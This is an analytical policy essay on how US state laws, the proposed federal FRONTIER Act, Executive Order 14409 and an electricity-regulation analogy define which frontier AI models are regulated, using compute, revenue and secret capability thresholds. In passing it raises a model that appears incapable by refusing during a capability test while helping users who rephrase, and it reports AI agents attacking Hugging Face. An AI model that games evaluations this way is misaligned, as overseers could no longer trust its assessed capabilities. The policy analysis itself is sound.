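The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have updated the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. The agency could have changed the compute figure but not the $100 million floor, which was fixed in the statute. Even a much lower compute threshold would therefore have missed a capable model that cost less than $100 million to train.

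In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to using cost and compute to decide which models to regulate. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring where a system was used, such as in critical decisions or with sensitive data, and for imposing strict standards on even basic functions if a large system performed them.

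SB 53 does little to meet the first objection. It still selects models by size, and its revenue test limits the heavier duties to the richest developers. It does reduce the burden of covering a harmless model, since it mostly requires disclosure, whereas SB 1047 would have required developers to have safeguards against catastrophic harm.

Newsom's veto message did not object to agency updates, so it does not explain why SB 53 gave them up. He wrote that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". The California State Assembly's *SB53 APCP Analysis July 2025* (2025) describes a version of SB 53 that still let the Attorney General update the developer definition through rulemaking. Committee amendments that July also added a $100 million revenue threshold to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups.

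By September, the sponsors had replaced the Attorney General's power with the Department's report to the legislature and raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. According to the California State Assembly's September analysis, the bill was narrowed "to address opposition concerns". The weaker review seems to result from bargaining over SB 53, though its sponsors may also have been wary of a second veto.

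The Department's review is still broader in one respect, because the Department can recommend replacing compute with another metric, while SB 1047's agency would have adjusted the numbers in a fixed formula.

### What the California Report recommended

After the veto, Newsom asked three academic and policy leaders to assemble a working group. The group published its conclusions in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) on 17 June 2025, while SB 53 was still before the Assembly. The report does not endorse any bill. It divides possible thresholds into four types, according to what the regulator measures.

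| Type of threshold | Example | When the developer knows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees or revenue | Before training | Misses small developers of powerful models |
| Cost | Training compute | Can estimate before training | Predicts risk poorly and needs frequent updates |
| Model | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | After development | Experts disagree on which tests to trust |
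| Impact | Number of commercial users | After deployment | Developers of open models may not know |

Bommasani and colleagues start from the purpose of the law. Legislators who want to protect start-ups can exempt businesses with few staff or low revenue, while those who want to prevent misuse of a dangerous ability should test for that ability. Practical constraints may force them to use a proxy. For example, a legislature cannot easily impose rules on how a developer handles training data if the developer learns only after release that the law covers it.

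The report also warns against letting a company decide for itself whether a law applies to it, citing an earlier New York AI policy that led to widespread "null compliance". SB 53 has some of this weakness because developers do their own compute accounting. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties for violations but would first need some reason to doubt a developer's figures. Three of the report's considerations closely match three of the five factors in SB 53's review clause: how early a developer can know, how easy the quantity is to measure and whether outsiders can check it.

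The working group recommended against relying on training compute alone. It said that compute, if lawmakers use it at all, may work best as a cheap initial filter, the role that Heim and Koessler also gave it. The group was also sceptical of generic company-level thresholds, because some leading AI developers are small by conventional measures, while a large company from another industry might be covered merely for experimenting with AI. SB 53 avoids covering such large companies by applying its revenue test only to developers who also meet the compute test, but a small company with a powerful model still escapes the heavier duties.

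Bommasani and colleagues wanted thresholds to be flexible enough "to avoid ossification", the hardening of a rule around an outdated measure. They thought revising the numbers was not enough and called for a way to change the metrics altogether. They cited the EU's Annex XIII criteria and scientific panel as examples of this flexibility. Their draft drew more than 60 submissions, and many respondents agreed that thresholds have to adapt. Respondents disagreed about how useful compute is, though everyone who discussed it acknowledged significant flaws.

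SB 53 follows this advice only in part. It provides for regular review of the metric, but the group wanted a mechanism for replacing it, and California can do that only by passing another law.

### How New York and Illinois adopted the same number

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, on 12 June 2025, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). The original text set both a threshold of 10^26 operations and a minimum compute cost of $100 million, and it also covered models distilled from frontier models. Amendments in March 2026 removed the cost minimum and the coverage of distilled models, bringing New York's definition closer to California's. Illinois SB 315 copied the California definition.

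The two deletions in New York have opposite effects. Removing the cost floor ended an exemption that would have covered more models as computing got cheaper. Spending $100 million on 10^26 operations means paying $1 per 10^18 operations, and an Nvidia A100 running at full speed performs about 1.1 × 10^18 in an hour. Once an hour on that chip costs less than about $1.10, a developer can pass 10^26 without reaching $100 million. Real training runs do not keep chips at full speed, so the rental price would have to fall further, but hardware gets cheaper every year.

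New York's original text could have covered a distilled model even if its own training compute was far below 10^26. The amendment removed distilled models, which narrowed the law where a compute threshold is weakest. The definition that California and Illinois share also leaves such models out, but the EU's counting rule for distilled models could still cover them.

### One number in three states

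With a common definition, a company can estimate its training compute once, by one method, and know whether its model counts as a frontier model in all three states. It also has less reason to move training or sales to a state with a looser threshold. Bommasani and colleagues considered harmonisation between states critical to reducing compliance burdens.

Because the three states share a definition, any error in it affects all of them. If a dangerous model needs only 5 × 10^25 operations, none of the three laws will cover it. The states also lose the chance to learn from each other. If New York had kept its rule on distilled models, officials elsewhere could have seen how many additional models it covered and whether developers could apply it.

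Every state whose law covers a developer has to raise its threshold to release that developer from unnecessary duties, but one state can act alone to cover a model that the shared definition misses, provided that the developer does business there. That state would give up the single compliance test, though, and companies would have a strong argument against being subjected to its experiment. California's review clause may not help much with coordination, because it requires the Department to consider international and federal thresholds but does not mention those of other states. Congress could replace all the definitions at once, and a pending federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would displace parts of these laws.

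## The FRONTIER Act: an agency that may raise thresholds but not lower them

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill starts from the same compute threshold as California's law. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the bill's thresholds by regulation but could not lower them below the figures in the statute.

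### Who the bill covers

Much as California does, the bill defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later substantial modifications. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. The bill adds two higher tiers of developer based on money, and the duties of each tier also apply to the tiers above it.

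| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Under Secretary |
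| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed independent verification organisation |

Both amounts include affiliates, and a developer has to meet both to enter a tier. The spending test corrects much of the weakness in California's revenue test. A laboratory that has spent $3 billion and earned $60 million over three years is a large frontier developer under the bill, whereas California would leave it with the lighter duties. But if it sold nothing, it would stay in the bill's lowest tier however much it spent.

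The top tier and the spending tests first appeared in the July bill. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that Obernolte and Trahan had released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on 4 June. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the draft's only higher tier was for frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, all of whom would have needed a licensed verifier. A release carried by Capitol Releases describes the July bill as a reworking of the draft's Commerce provisions after seven weeks of feedback.

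The compute threshold would also limit the Secretary of Commerce's emergency power to suspend or restrict the development or use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk using much the same levels of harm as California does. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27, a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations would fall outside both this power and the reporting rules. An emergency order would also cover later models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs, whatever their own compute, but the definition of a frontier model has no such rule for distilled models.

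### The power to raise the thresholds

Under section 3(f), the Under Secretary may increase the compute, revenue and spending thresholds. Each must be at the level "best calculated" to cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and to exclude the rest. The Under Secretary must consider advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency, changes in the cost of developing models, inflation and the likely effect on covered companies.

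At least every two years, the Under Secretary must decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the decision and its basis. An increase takes effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule is published. The European Commission has no comparable deadline for reviewing its threshold, and California's Department of Technology can only make recommendations.

Inflation is a good reason to raise the dollar thresholds, but efficiency gains are usually a reason to lower thresholds. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to build a dangerous model. More efficient hardware makes 10^26 operations cheaper without changing what they can produce, so a developer who spends less than $1 billion could train a dangerous model. In both cases the best threshold is lower than the one in the bill, but the Under Secretary can't lower it.

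It is hard to see when the bill's standard would justify raising the compute threshold. The EU and California aim to cover the most advanced models of the day, so they have reason to raise their thresholds as training runs grow. The FRONTIER Act aims at catastrophic risk, and a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2028 will probably be more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2026. To raise the threshold, the Under Secretary would need evidence that models just above it are harmless anyway, perhaps because 10^26 was too cautious from the start or because defences have improved. Growth in the number of models above 10^26 would not be enough.

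The published review only has to address whether an increase is warranted. An Under Secretary who thought the threshold was too high could say so in the decision, and Congress could then lower it, but the bill doesn't require the Under Secretary to raise the issue.

The text also leaves some doubt about whether the Under Secretary could reverse an increase. Suppose a rule raises the threshold to 10^27 and new evidence then supports lowering it to 3 × 10^26. The lower figure is still an increase over the number in the statute, and agencies can normally amend their own rules, so the change is probably lawful. But a developer that the change would bring back under the law could argue that a power to "increase" the threshold does not include lowering it later. That uncertainty gives a careful Under Secretary a reason not to raise the threshold at all.

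### The case for an upward-only power

Rep. Obernolte promised developers "clear rules of the road" in his office's announcement. Letting the agency raise thresholds but not lower them serves that aim well, because a company that trains its models with less than 10^26 operations could plan for years knowing that no official can bring it under the law.

The penalties are another reason to leave any expansion to Congress, since it is reasonable to want elected legislators to decide who faces them. A developer who breaks the reporting rules could owe up to $1 million per violation per day, and anyone who wilfully violates an emergency order could go to prison for up to ten years. Having too many models to oversee may also be a bigger problem for the regulator than having too few, since Epoch AI's median projection is 235 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030.

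But Congress could let the Under Secretary lower the threshold as well as raise it and still keep most of this predictability. It could set a lower limit, such as 10^25, and keep the 180-day delay. Small developers brought under the law by a lower threshold would mostly have to publish reports and disclose incidents, because the heavier duties depend on revenue and spending.

Congress could also define coverage by a fixed level of capability instead of a fixed amount of compute. The version of SB 1047 that California's Senate passed in May 2024 did this, according to the Institute for Law and AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that amount. Under such a law, lowering the compute threshold would only preserve the coverage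 legislators originally chose. But developers would have to predict benchmark performance before training. Legislators later replaced the capability test with the $100 million cost floor, after complaints that the bill would stifle innovation.

Barring the agency from lowering thresholds protects companies from an official who wants to regulate everyone. But the bill does not limit how far the agency can raise them, so the public has no similar protection from an official who wants to exempt every developer. A court could overturn an increase that ignored the statutory criteria, but only if someone sued. The developers it exempted would have no reason to sue, and members of the public might struggle to show the direct injury that federal courts require.

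Section 9 of the bill as introduced would limit states' ability to fill the gap by barring them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The ban would protect developers of any AI model, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A company that trained a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations would have no duties under the bill, and states could not impose their own on those subjects. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of the ban.

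Trahan has since proposed to change this. On 19 November she released a summary of an updated bill that would preserve state laws that are more protective, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). States could then cover models that the federal threshold misses, so the agency's inability to lower that threshold would be much less of a problem.

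### How US law slows and limits updates

The bill requires ordinary notice-and-comment rulemaking. The agency must answer the comments it receives, and the final rule normally takes effect 30 to 60 days after it is published. *Legal Considerations* estimates that getting from the start of the process to the final text takes several months to several years. For economically significant rules, review by the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs typically adds several months.

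An agency can skip public comment or the waiting period if it has "good cause". In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, waived the 30-day waiting period for a rule on selling AI chips to China. The Under Secretary could probably use this exception to skip public comment, but not to shorten the 180-day delay, because the bill imposes that delay separately.

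If the rulemaking took a year, an increase would apply about 18 months after work began. Until then the law would still cover some harmless models, which is a fairly minor problem. If the Under Secretary could also lower the threshold, a similar delay would leave dangerous models uncovered, so Congress would have more reason to speed up the procedure. Congress can pass a statute that shortens or removes the comment period, sets a deadline for the final rule, or waives the White House review.

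Companies can also challenge the rule in court. Courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, under a doctrine called Chevron deference. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in 2024, so judges now decide for themselves which reading is best.

*Legal Considerations* illustrates the difference with a dispute over the phrase "small electric motor" in an energy efficiency statute. In 2010 the Department of Energy defined it to include motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was not small. The court upheld the rule because it found the statute ambiguous and the department's definition reasonable. Today a court might instead compare the two definitions and choose the one that better fits the statute.

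*Loper Bright* matters less when Congress expressly tells an agency to define a term, so raising a threshold under section 3(f) should be fairly safe from legal challenge. However, section 3(f) carelessly refers to lettered subsections of section 2, which has numbered paragraphs. The intended paragraphs are easy to work out, and Congress could easily correct the references before passing the bill.

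An Under Secretary who wanted to cover efficient models could try to count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, as the EU does. That would push some American models over 10^26 without changing the threshold, but it would be much harder to defend in court. Apart from criteria for a "substantial modification", the bill gives the Under Secretary no express power over how developers count compute, and Trahan's office describes the bill's rulemaking authority as "narrow".

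The Constitution also limits how much rulemaking power Congress can delegate. A statute must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, which is an easy standard to meet. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for failing it only twice, both times in 1935. The instruction to cover whatever presents catastrophic risk would almost certainly meet the standard, whether the agency raised or lowered the threshold.

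Some commentators expect the Court to become stricter. In a 2019 dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch argued that Congress must make all the relevant policy decisions and leave agencies only the details. An upward-only power would be safer under that approach, because the Under Secretary could never extend the law's penalties to a developer below the threshold Congress set.

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations* gives the hypothetical example of an agency with a broad power to update the "technical conditions" that define a frontier model. The agency uses a compute threshold for ten years, until a new kind of AI reaches the frontier with little training compute. It then adds a capability threshold, and a sceptical court rejects it because Congress never clearly approved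 such an expansion.

Congress can reduce this risk by explicitly authorising the Under Secretary in the statute to lower the compute threshold or add a capability test, which would leave a court much less room to find the authorisation unclear. Current law therefore doesn't require the sponsors to limit the Under Secretary to raising the threshold, although that limit does make a successful lawsuit less likely.

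Agencies sometimes avoid writing technical details themselves by citing an outside standard in a regulation, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. Under federal rules, the citation covers only the edition that the agency approved, so the agency still has to amend its regulation to adopt a new edition. If a regulation cited one edition of an AI benchmark and the benchmark's makers later corrected their questions, the agency would have to amend the regulation to use the corrected version.

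### How the bill keeps test methods current

The bill leaves the choice of test methods largely to independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that the Under Secretary licenses to assess very large frontier developers. An applicant must submit a plan that lists its benchmarks, metrics and methods and explains how it will keep them up to date as frontier models change. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find every part of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. If technology later makes an IVO's methods obsolete, the Under Secretary must revoke its licence.

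Each IVO must report on its developer at least every six months. If it concludes that new capabilities or other information invalidate an earlier favourable finding, it must send a further report within seven days. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment to reproduce or check a result. An IVO could therefore replace an outdated benchmark within weeks if its approved plan allowed it, while changing the compute threshold would take many months.

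Revocation may be hard to use. The bill has no test for when a method is obsolete, and an IVO has little reason to admit that its methods no longer work. The Under Secretary would need staff who could recognise the problem, though panels of outside experts could help. If only two or three IVOs held licences, revoking one could leave a developer without a verifier. A deadline to replace the outdated method would be a more usable penalty. The Under Secretary could create this penalty because the bill calls for rules on corrective action as well as loss of a licence.

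Letting each IVO choose its methods also makes results harder to compare. Two IVOs could use different benchmarks and reach different conclusions about similar models. An IVO that replaces a benchmark may not be able to tell whether risk has risen since its last report. The Under Secretary could require some common tests through the minimum requirements for assessments, but updating those tests would take another rulemaking.

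Another problem is that IVOs must decide whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A benchmark can measure how well a model attacks computer networks, but not this balance. Two IVOs with the same test results could still disagree because they value the benefits differently.

### An office without a budget

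The bill gives the Under Secretary many duties but almost no resources. Within 180 days of enactment, the office would have to issue rules on safety frameworks, IVO licensing and model modifications, and set up confidential systems for reporting incidents and risks. Only one sentence, in the list of definitions, creates the post, and it has the Secretary of Commerce make the appointment. No section authorises funding for the office, and the Under Secretary can charge large frontier developers fees only to cover the cost of registering them.

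The June draft provided more resources. It gave the work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing body within the Department of Commerce, and authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The Center could also have charged fees to IVOs and large developers and paid technical experts above the usual federal scale.

Congress could still fund the new office through its ordinary spending bills. If it did not, an overworked Under Secretary would have a reason to raise the thresholds even if the risks had not fallen, because the office would then have fewer developers to supervise. The requirement to publish the basis for each decision would make this harder to hide, but outsiders would need access to similar evidence to challenge a decision.

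### Status in December 2026

The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee. In August Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the bill, was seeking a September markup, where a committee amends a bill and votes on it. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, he also wanted to add rules on containing models. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September. Trahan's November summary promised a new version, but she had not released its full text by the end of that month, so the wording of any revised threshold power was still unknown.

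A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down powerful AI systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that it would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Like the cost minimum that New York dropped, the training-cost test would exempt more models as computing gets cheaper.

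Unpassed bills expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Obernolte and Trahan would probably have to reintroduce theirs. Democrats will then control both chambers, but in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain, despite interest from both parties.

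## Executive Order 14409: a secret capability test set by an intelligence agency

The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, but the federal government already reviews some frontier models before release under an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) relies on a secret capability threshold for cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and contains no compute or revenue threshold. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, makes the final decision.

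### What section 3 requires

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, which could mean setting the threshold or deciding whether a particular model crosses it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes the phrase to mean both, and objects that no outside expert could then catch the agency's errors.

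The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework in which a developer can ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. This disclaimer covers only section 3, so it does not limit any power the government has under other laws, including export controls.

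The agencies must "maintain" the benchmark, so they can change both the tests and the threshold without the public comment and 180-day delay that the FRONTIER Act would require. That speed is useful because models were already becoming too capable for the existing hacking tests by July, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). But outsiders would not know that the threshold had changed, or whether officials changed it because of new evidence, a staff shortage or a company's complaint.

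The order covers only cyber capabilities. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argues that the government should also consider chemical, biological and nuclear risks and a model's ability to speed up AI research. Another researcher there wants the NSA to examine models that companies use internally and never release, because the 30-day window applies only when a company plans a release.

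### What companies saw in August

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time, but it did not publish it. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, officials presented the framework to invited companies, which could not scan or photograph it. Most of what is publicly known about the framework therefore comes from anonymous accounts.

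Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August cited sources who described a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30 days, developers would limit their employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would review the model. They encouraged companies to submit nearly final models.

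"State-of-the-art" makes this a relative threshold, like the EU's, but the order could be read as setting a fixed level of cyber ability. A model that hacks as well as last year's leader but worse than this year's could meet the fixed threshold and not the relative one. The classified threshold may settle this, but companies had apparently not learned how. In September, a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the definition amounted to the government telling industry "you know what I mean".

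The framework also excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a consultant, Joseph Hoefer, who argued that the framework was never the right tool for advanced Chinese open models. I agree, since a voluntary American review has little influence over Chinese developers. But the exclusion also covers American open models. Reviewing those before release would be especially valuable, because a developer can restrict a closed model after finding a problem but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

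In early September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". His remark does not show whether the NSA designated Astra as a covered model. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither companies nor the administration has to disclose results or even participation.

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026), and there was no public sign of it by early December. The White House has been more open about a separate voluntary accord with AI companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that signatories would hire external auditors by the end of December and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

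### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

The government intervened in two releases before the framework was due. According to the Brennan Center (2026), in the second week of June it banned foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, describes the result as a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export control order. Customers had no warning. Fable 5 returned around the start of July.

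The Department of Commerce formally made the decision. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes it to a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and former AI adviser David Sacks. Wiles and Bessent later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government. OpenAI restricted the release under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). De Mooy puts this restricted stage at two weeks. The government has published no criteria for choosing the organisations.

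These cases show that the government can restrict a model without using section 3, so a developer who declines the voluntary review now has reason to fear an export control order instead. They cannot show how well the classified test works, because the agencies had until 1 August to finish it. The law firm Ropes & Gray had warned in June that the voluntary terms could become expectations, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary "in name only". That is slightly overstated, since a company can still legally refuse a review, but it describes the pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI well.

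The government restricted Fable 5 after its release but restricted GPT-5.6 before its release. Officials may have found different risks in the two models, or learned from the first case to act earlier. Politics may also have mattered, given the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Without published criteria or reasons, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. A public threshold would have let Anthropic test its model against the same standard before release, though officials could still have used export controls.

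### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The government already had an office for testing frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The order gives NIST a consulting role but does not mention CAISI.

CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, and CAISI's head, Chris Fall, was reportedly among those briefed on the model's capabilities. Transformer concludes that these evaluations had little influence on the outcome. It also found that the companies' published reports on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 credited Britain's AI Security Institute with finding several vulnerabilities, and CAISI with none. CAISI may have found some that the companies did not disclose, but it also had far fewer resources. Transformer puts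 its funding this year at about $15 million, including part of a loan, and the British institute's at almost six times as much.

CAISI's position has since weakened. In June, the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments. *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), written by a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible. By November, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it had no permanent head. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) cites two former officials who said that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

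Until June, CAISI published evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, that covered the models' security weaknesses. The government can therefore release at least some test results without revealing its methods. But anyone could download and test those models, so the reports revealed less than a report on an unreleased American model would.

### What secrecy protects

Secret tasks keep a benchmark usable for longer. If developers train on the questions, deliberately or by accident, a high score may reflect memory more than skill. This is a good reason to hide the tasks, but not to hide the kinds of ability they measure. Keeping the tasks secret also depends on where the test runs, because a developer who hosts the model during testing could record them and train on them later. The reported security rules protect the model from theft, but it is not clear that they hide the tasks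 from its developer.

Secrecy might also stop developers from tuning a model to score just below the threshold. If tuning removes a dangerous ability, the public is safer and the threshold has worked. Tuning is a problem when the model only seems incapable, perhaps because it refuses during the test but helps a user who rephrases the request. Secret tasks and persistent testers protect against this more than a secret threshold does. A large developer may also work out roughly where the threshold is by asking the government about successive versions of a model. A newcomer with a single model can't do this, so secrecy favours established companies.

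The national security argument is the most convincing. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) accepts that classification prevents adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. A task might also contain an unpatched flaw or an attack technique that few people know. But the public already knows that governments worry about models that can break into protected networks unaided, so listing that ability as a criterion would help an attacker little.

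### Whether companies can plan and outsiders can check

Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets classified criteria. Publishing the criteria would only partly fix this, because capability tests come too late for early planning. De Mooy therefore suggests a public, regularly updated screen based on compute or capability, followed by classified tests. US electricity regulators also combine a published screen with a fuller examination.

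Leading developers can probably guess that their next model will be covered, but smaller ones may find it harder to tell. Semafor reported industry concerns that companies left out of the August briefing might not volunteer because they knew too little about the framework. Many of these companies may have models too weak to be covered, but they can't confirm that from a document they have not seen.

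A secret test may also measure capability poorly, since a model might solve isolated hacking puzzles but fail against a defended network, or the reverse. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations in secure facilities. These centres don't depend on AI developers for money, but they work under contract for the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA. They might therefore find it easier to disagree with a developer than with the agency.

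### Secret tasks with published error rates

The NSA could also publish some measures of the test's reliability without revealing any tasks. Suppose a model is covered if it solves at least 50 of a test's 100 independent tasks. A model that solves 45% of such tasks in the long run has about an 18% chance of reaching 50 by luck. With 400 tasks and the same 50% threshold, the chance falls to about 2.5%. Publishing the number of tasks and how often repeated tests change the result would let outsiders judge how likely such errors are.

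The agency would find it harder to measure how often the test clears a dangerous model, because it would have to follow cleared models after release and will review only a few models each year. If none of the first ten cleared models proved dangerous, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. An early published error rate would therefore need a wide margin of error, and Congress might need a classified account of any misses.

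| Part of the review | Risk of publishing it | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and solutions | Reveals attack methods and lets developers train on the answers | Assessors with security clearance |
| Kinds of ability tested | Small if the descriptions are general | Developers planning a model |
| Score that triggers coverage | Helps a developer aim just below it | Developers, Congress |
| Number of tasks and repeat-test error | Very small | Outside experts |
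| Length and outcome of a review | May disclose an unreleased product | Customers, after release |

De Mooy also wants a fixed time limit, release by default when it expires, and a written explanation and appeal for the developer. These measures go further than publishing criteria, because they would restrict what officials can do. The White House could publish the framework without changing the order, which classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. An appeal that a developer could enforce in court would probably need a statute, since under section 5 the order creates no enforceable rights against the government.

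## Electricity sellers: a published screen followed by a fuller test

De Mooy proposes a public screen for AI models, followed by closer tests. The United States has regulated wholesale electricity sellers in a similar way since 2004. Wholesale buyers are mostly utilities that resell the power to homes and businesses. Since 1935 the Federal Power Act has required wholesale prices to be "just and reasonable", but it does not define the phrase or name a metric. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which enforces the Act, had to choose its own metrics and has replaced them as the industry changed, without asking Congress to amend the law.

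Regulators traditionally calculated a reasonable price from the seller's costs. In 1988 FERC began to consider sellers' requests to charge market prices instead. Competition should keep those prices reasonable unless the seller has market power, the ability to hold prices above the competitive level. Market power is a particular danger in electricity because customers barely reduce their use when the price rises, so a large seller can profit by withholding some of its output. FERC therefore checks each seller for market power before allowing it to charge market prices.

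### Two tests that FERC abandoned

An imaginary utility shows how the tests differ. It owns power plants with a capacity of 10,000 megawatts (MW), and other companies own 1,000 MW in the same area. Neighbouring areas have another 45,000 MW, but the transmission lines can bring in only 1,000 MW of that.

In the 1990s FERC used a market-share test called hub-and-spoke. A seller calculated its share of generating capacity in its own area and in each directly connected area, and FERC looked for shares of 20% or less. The test counted every plant in the neighbouring areas as able to supply the area being tested. The imaginary utility would therefore have 10,000 of 56,000 MW, or 18%, and pass. If FERC had counted only the imports that the lines could carry, the share would have been 83%.

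FERC's *Order on Rehearing and Modifying Interim Generation Market Power Analysis and Mitigation* (2004) explains that hub-and-spoke worked reasonably well while most utilities were monopolies that traded little power with each other, but became inadequate as independent producers and traders entered the market. *Measuring Market Power* (2002), an energy law article, traces the debate over replacing hub-and-spoke to a FERC commissioner's 2001 dissent.

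On 20 November 2001 FERC replaced hub-and-spoke with the Supply Margin Assessment. FERC's *Commission Announces New, Interim Generation Market Power Screen and Mitigation Policy* (2001) describes two improvements. The new test accounted for transmission limits and checked whether a seller was pivotal, meaning the area could not meet its peak demand without some of that seller's capacity. A pivotal seller can demand a high price and still be sure of selling some electricity.

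To apply the test, FERC compared the seller's capacity with the supply margin, the amount by which the area's available supply exceeds peak demand. If peak demand in the imaginary utility's area is 9,900 MW, the 12,000 MW of available supply leaves a margin of 2,100 MW. The utility fails because its 10,000 MW of capacity exceeds that margin.

FERC applied the test that same day to three large utility groups, AEP, Entergy and Southern, and all three failed in their home areas. FERC ordered them to offer their spare power at prices based on cost. Oil & Gas Journal's *FERC gives utilities 15 days to respond to market power finding* quoted a Southern spokesman as saying the company had received no advance notice. The Florida Public Service Commission, a state regulator, also objected that FERC had changed a fundamental policy without adequate notice. A month later FERC postponed the price controls.

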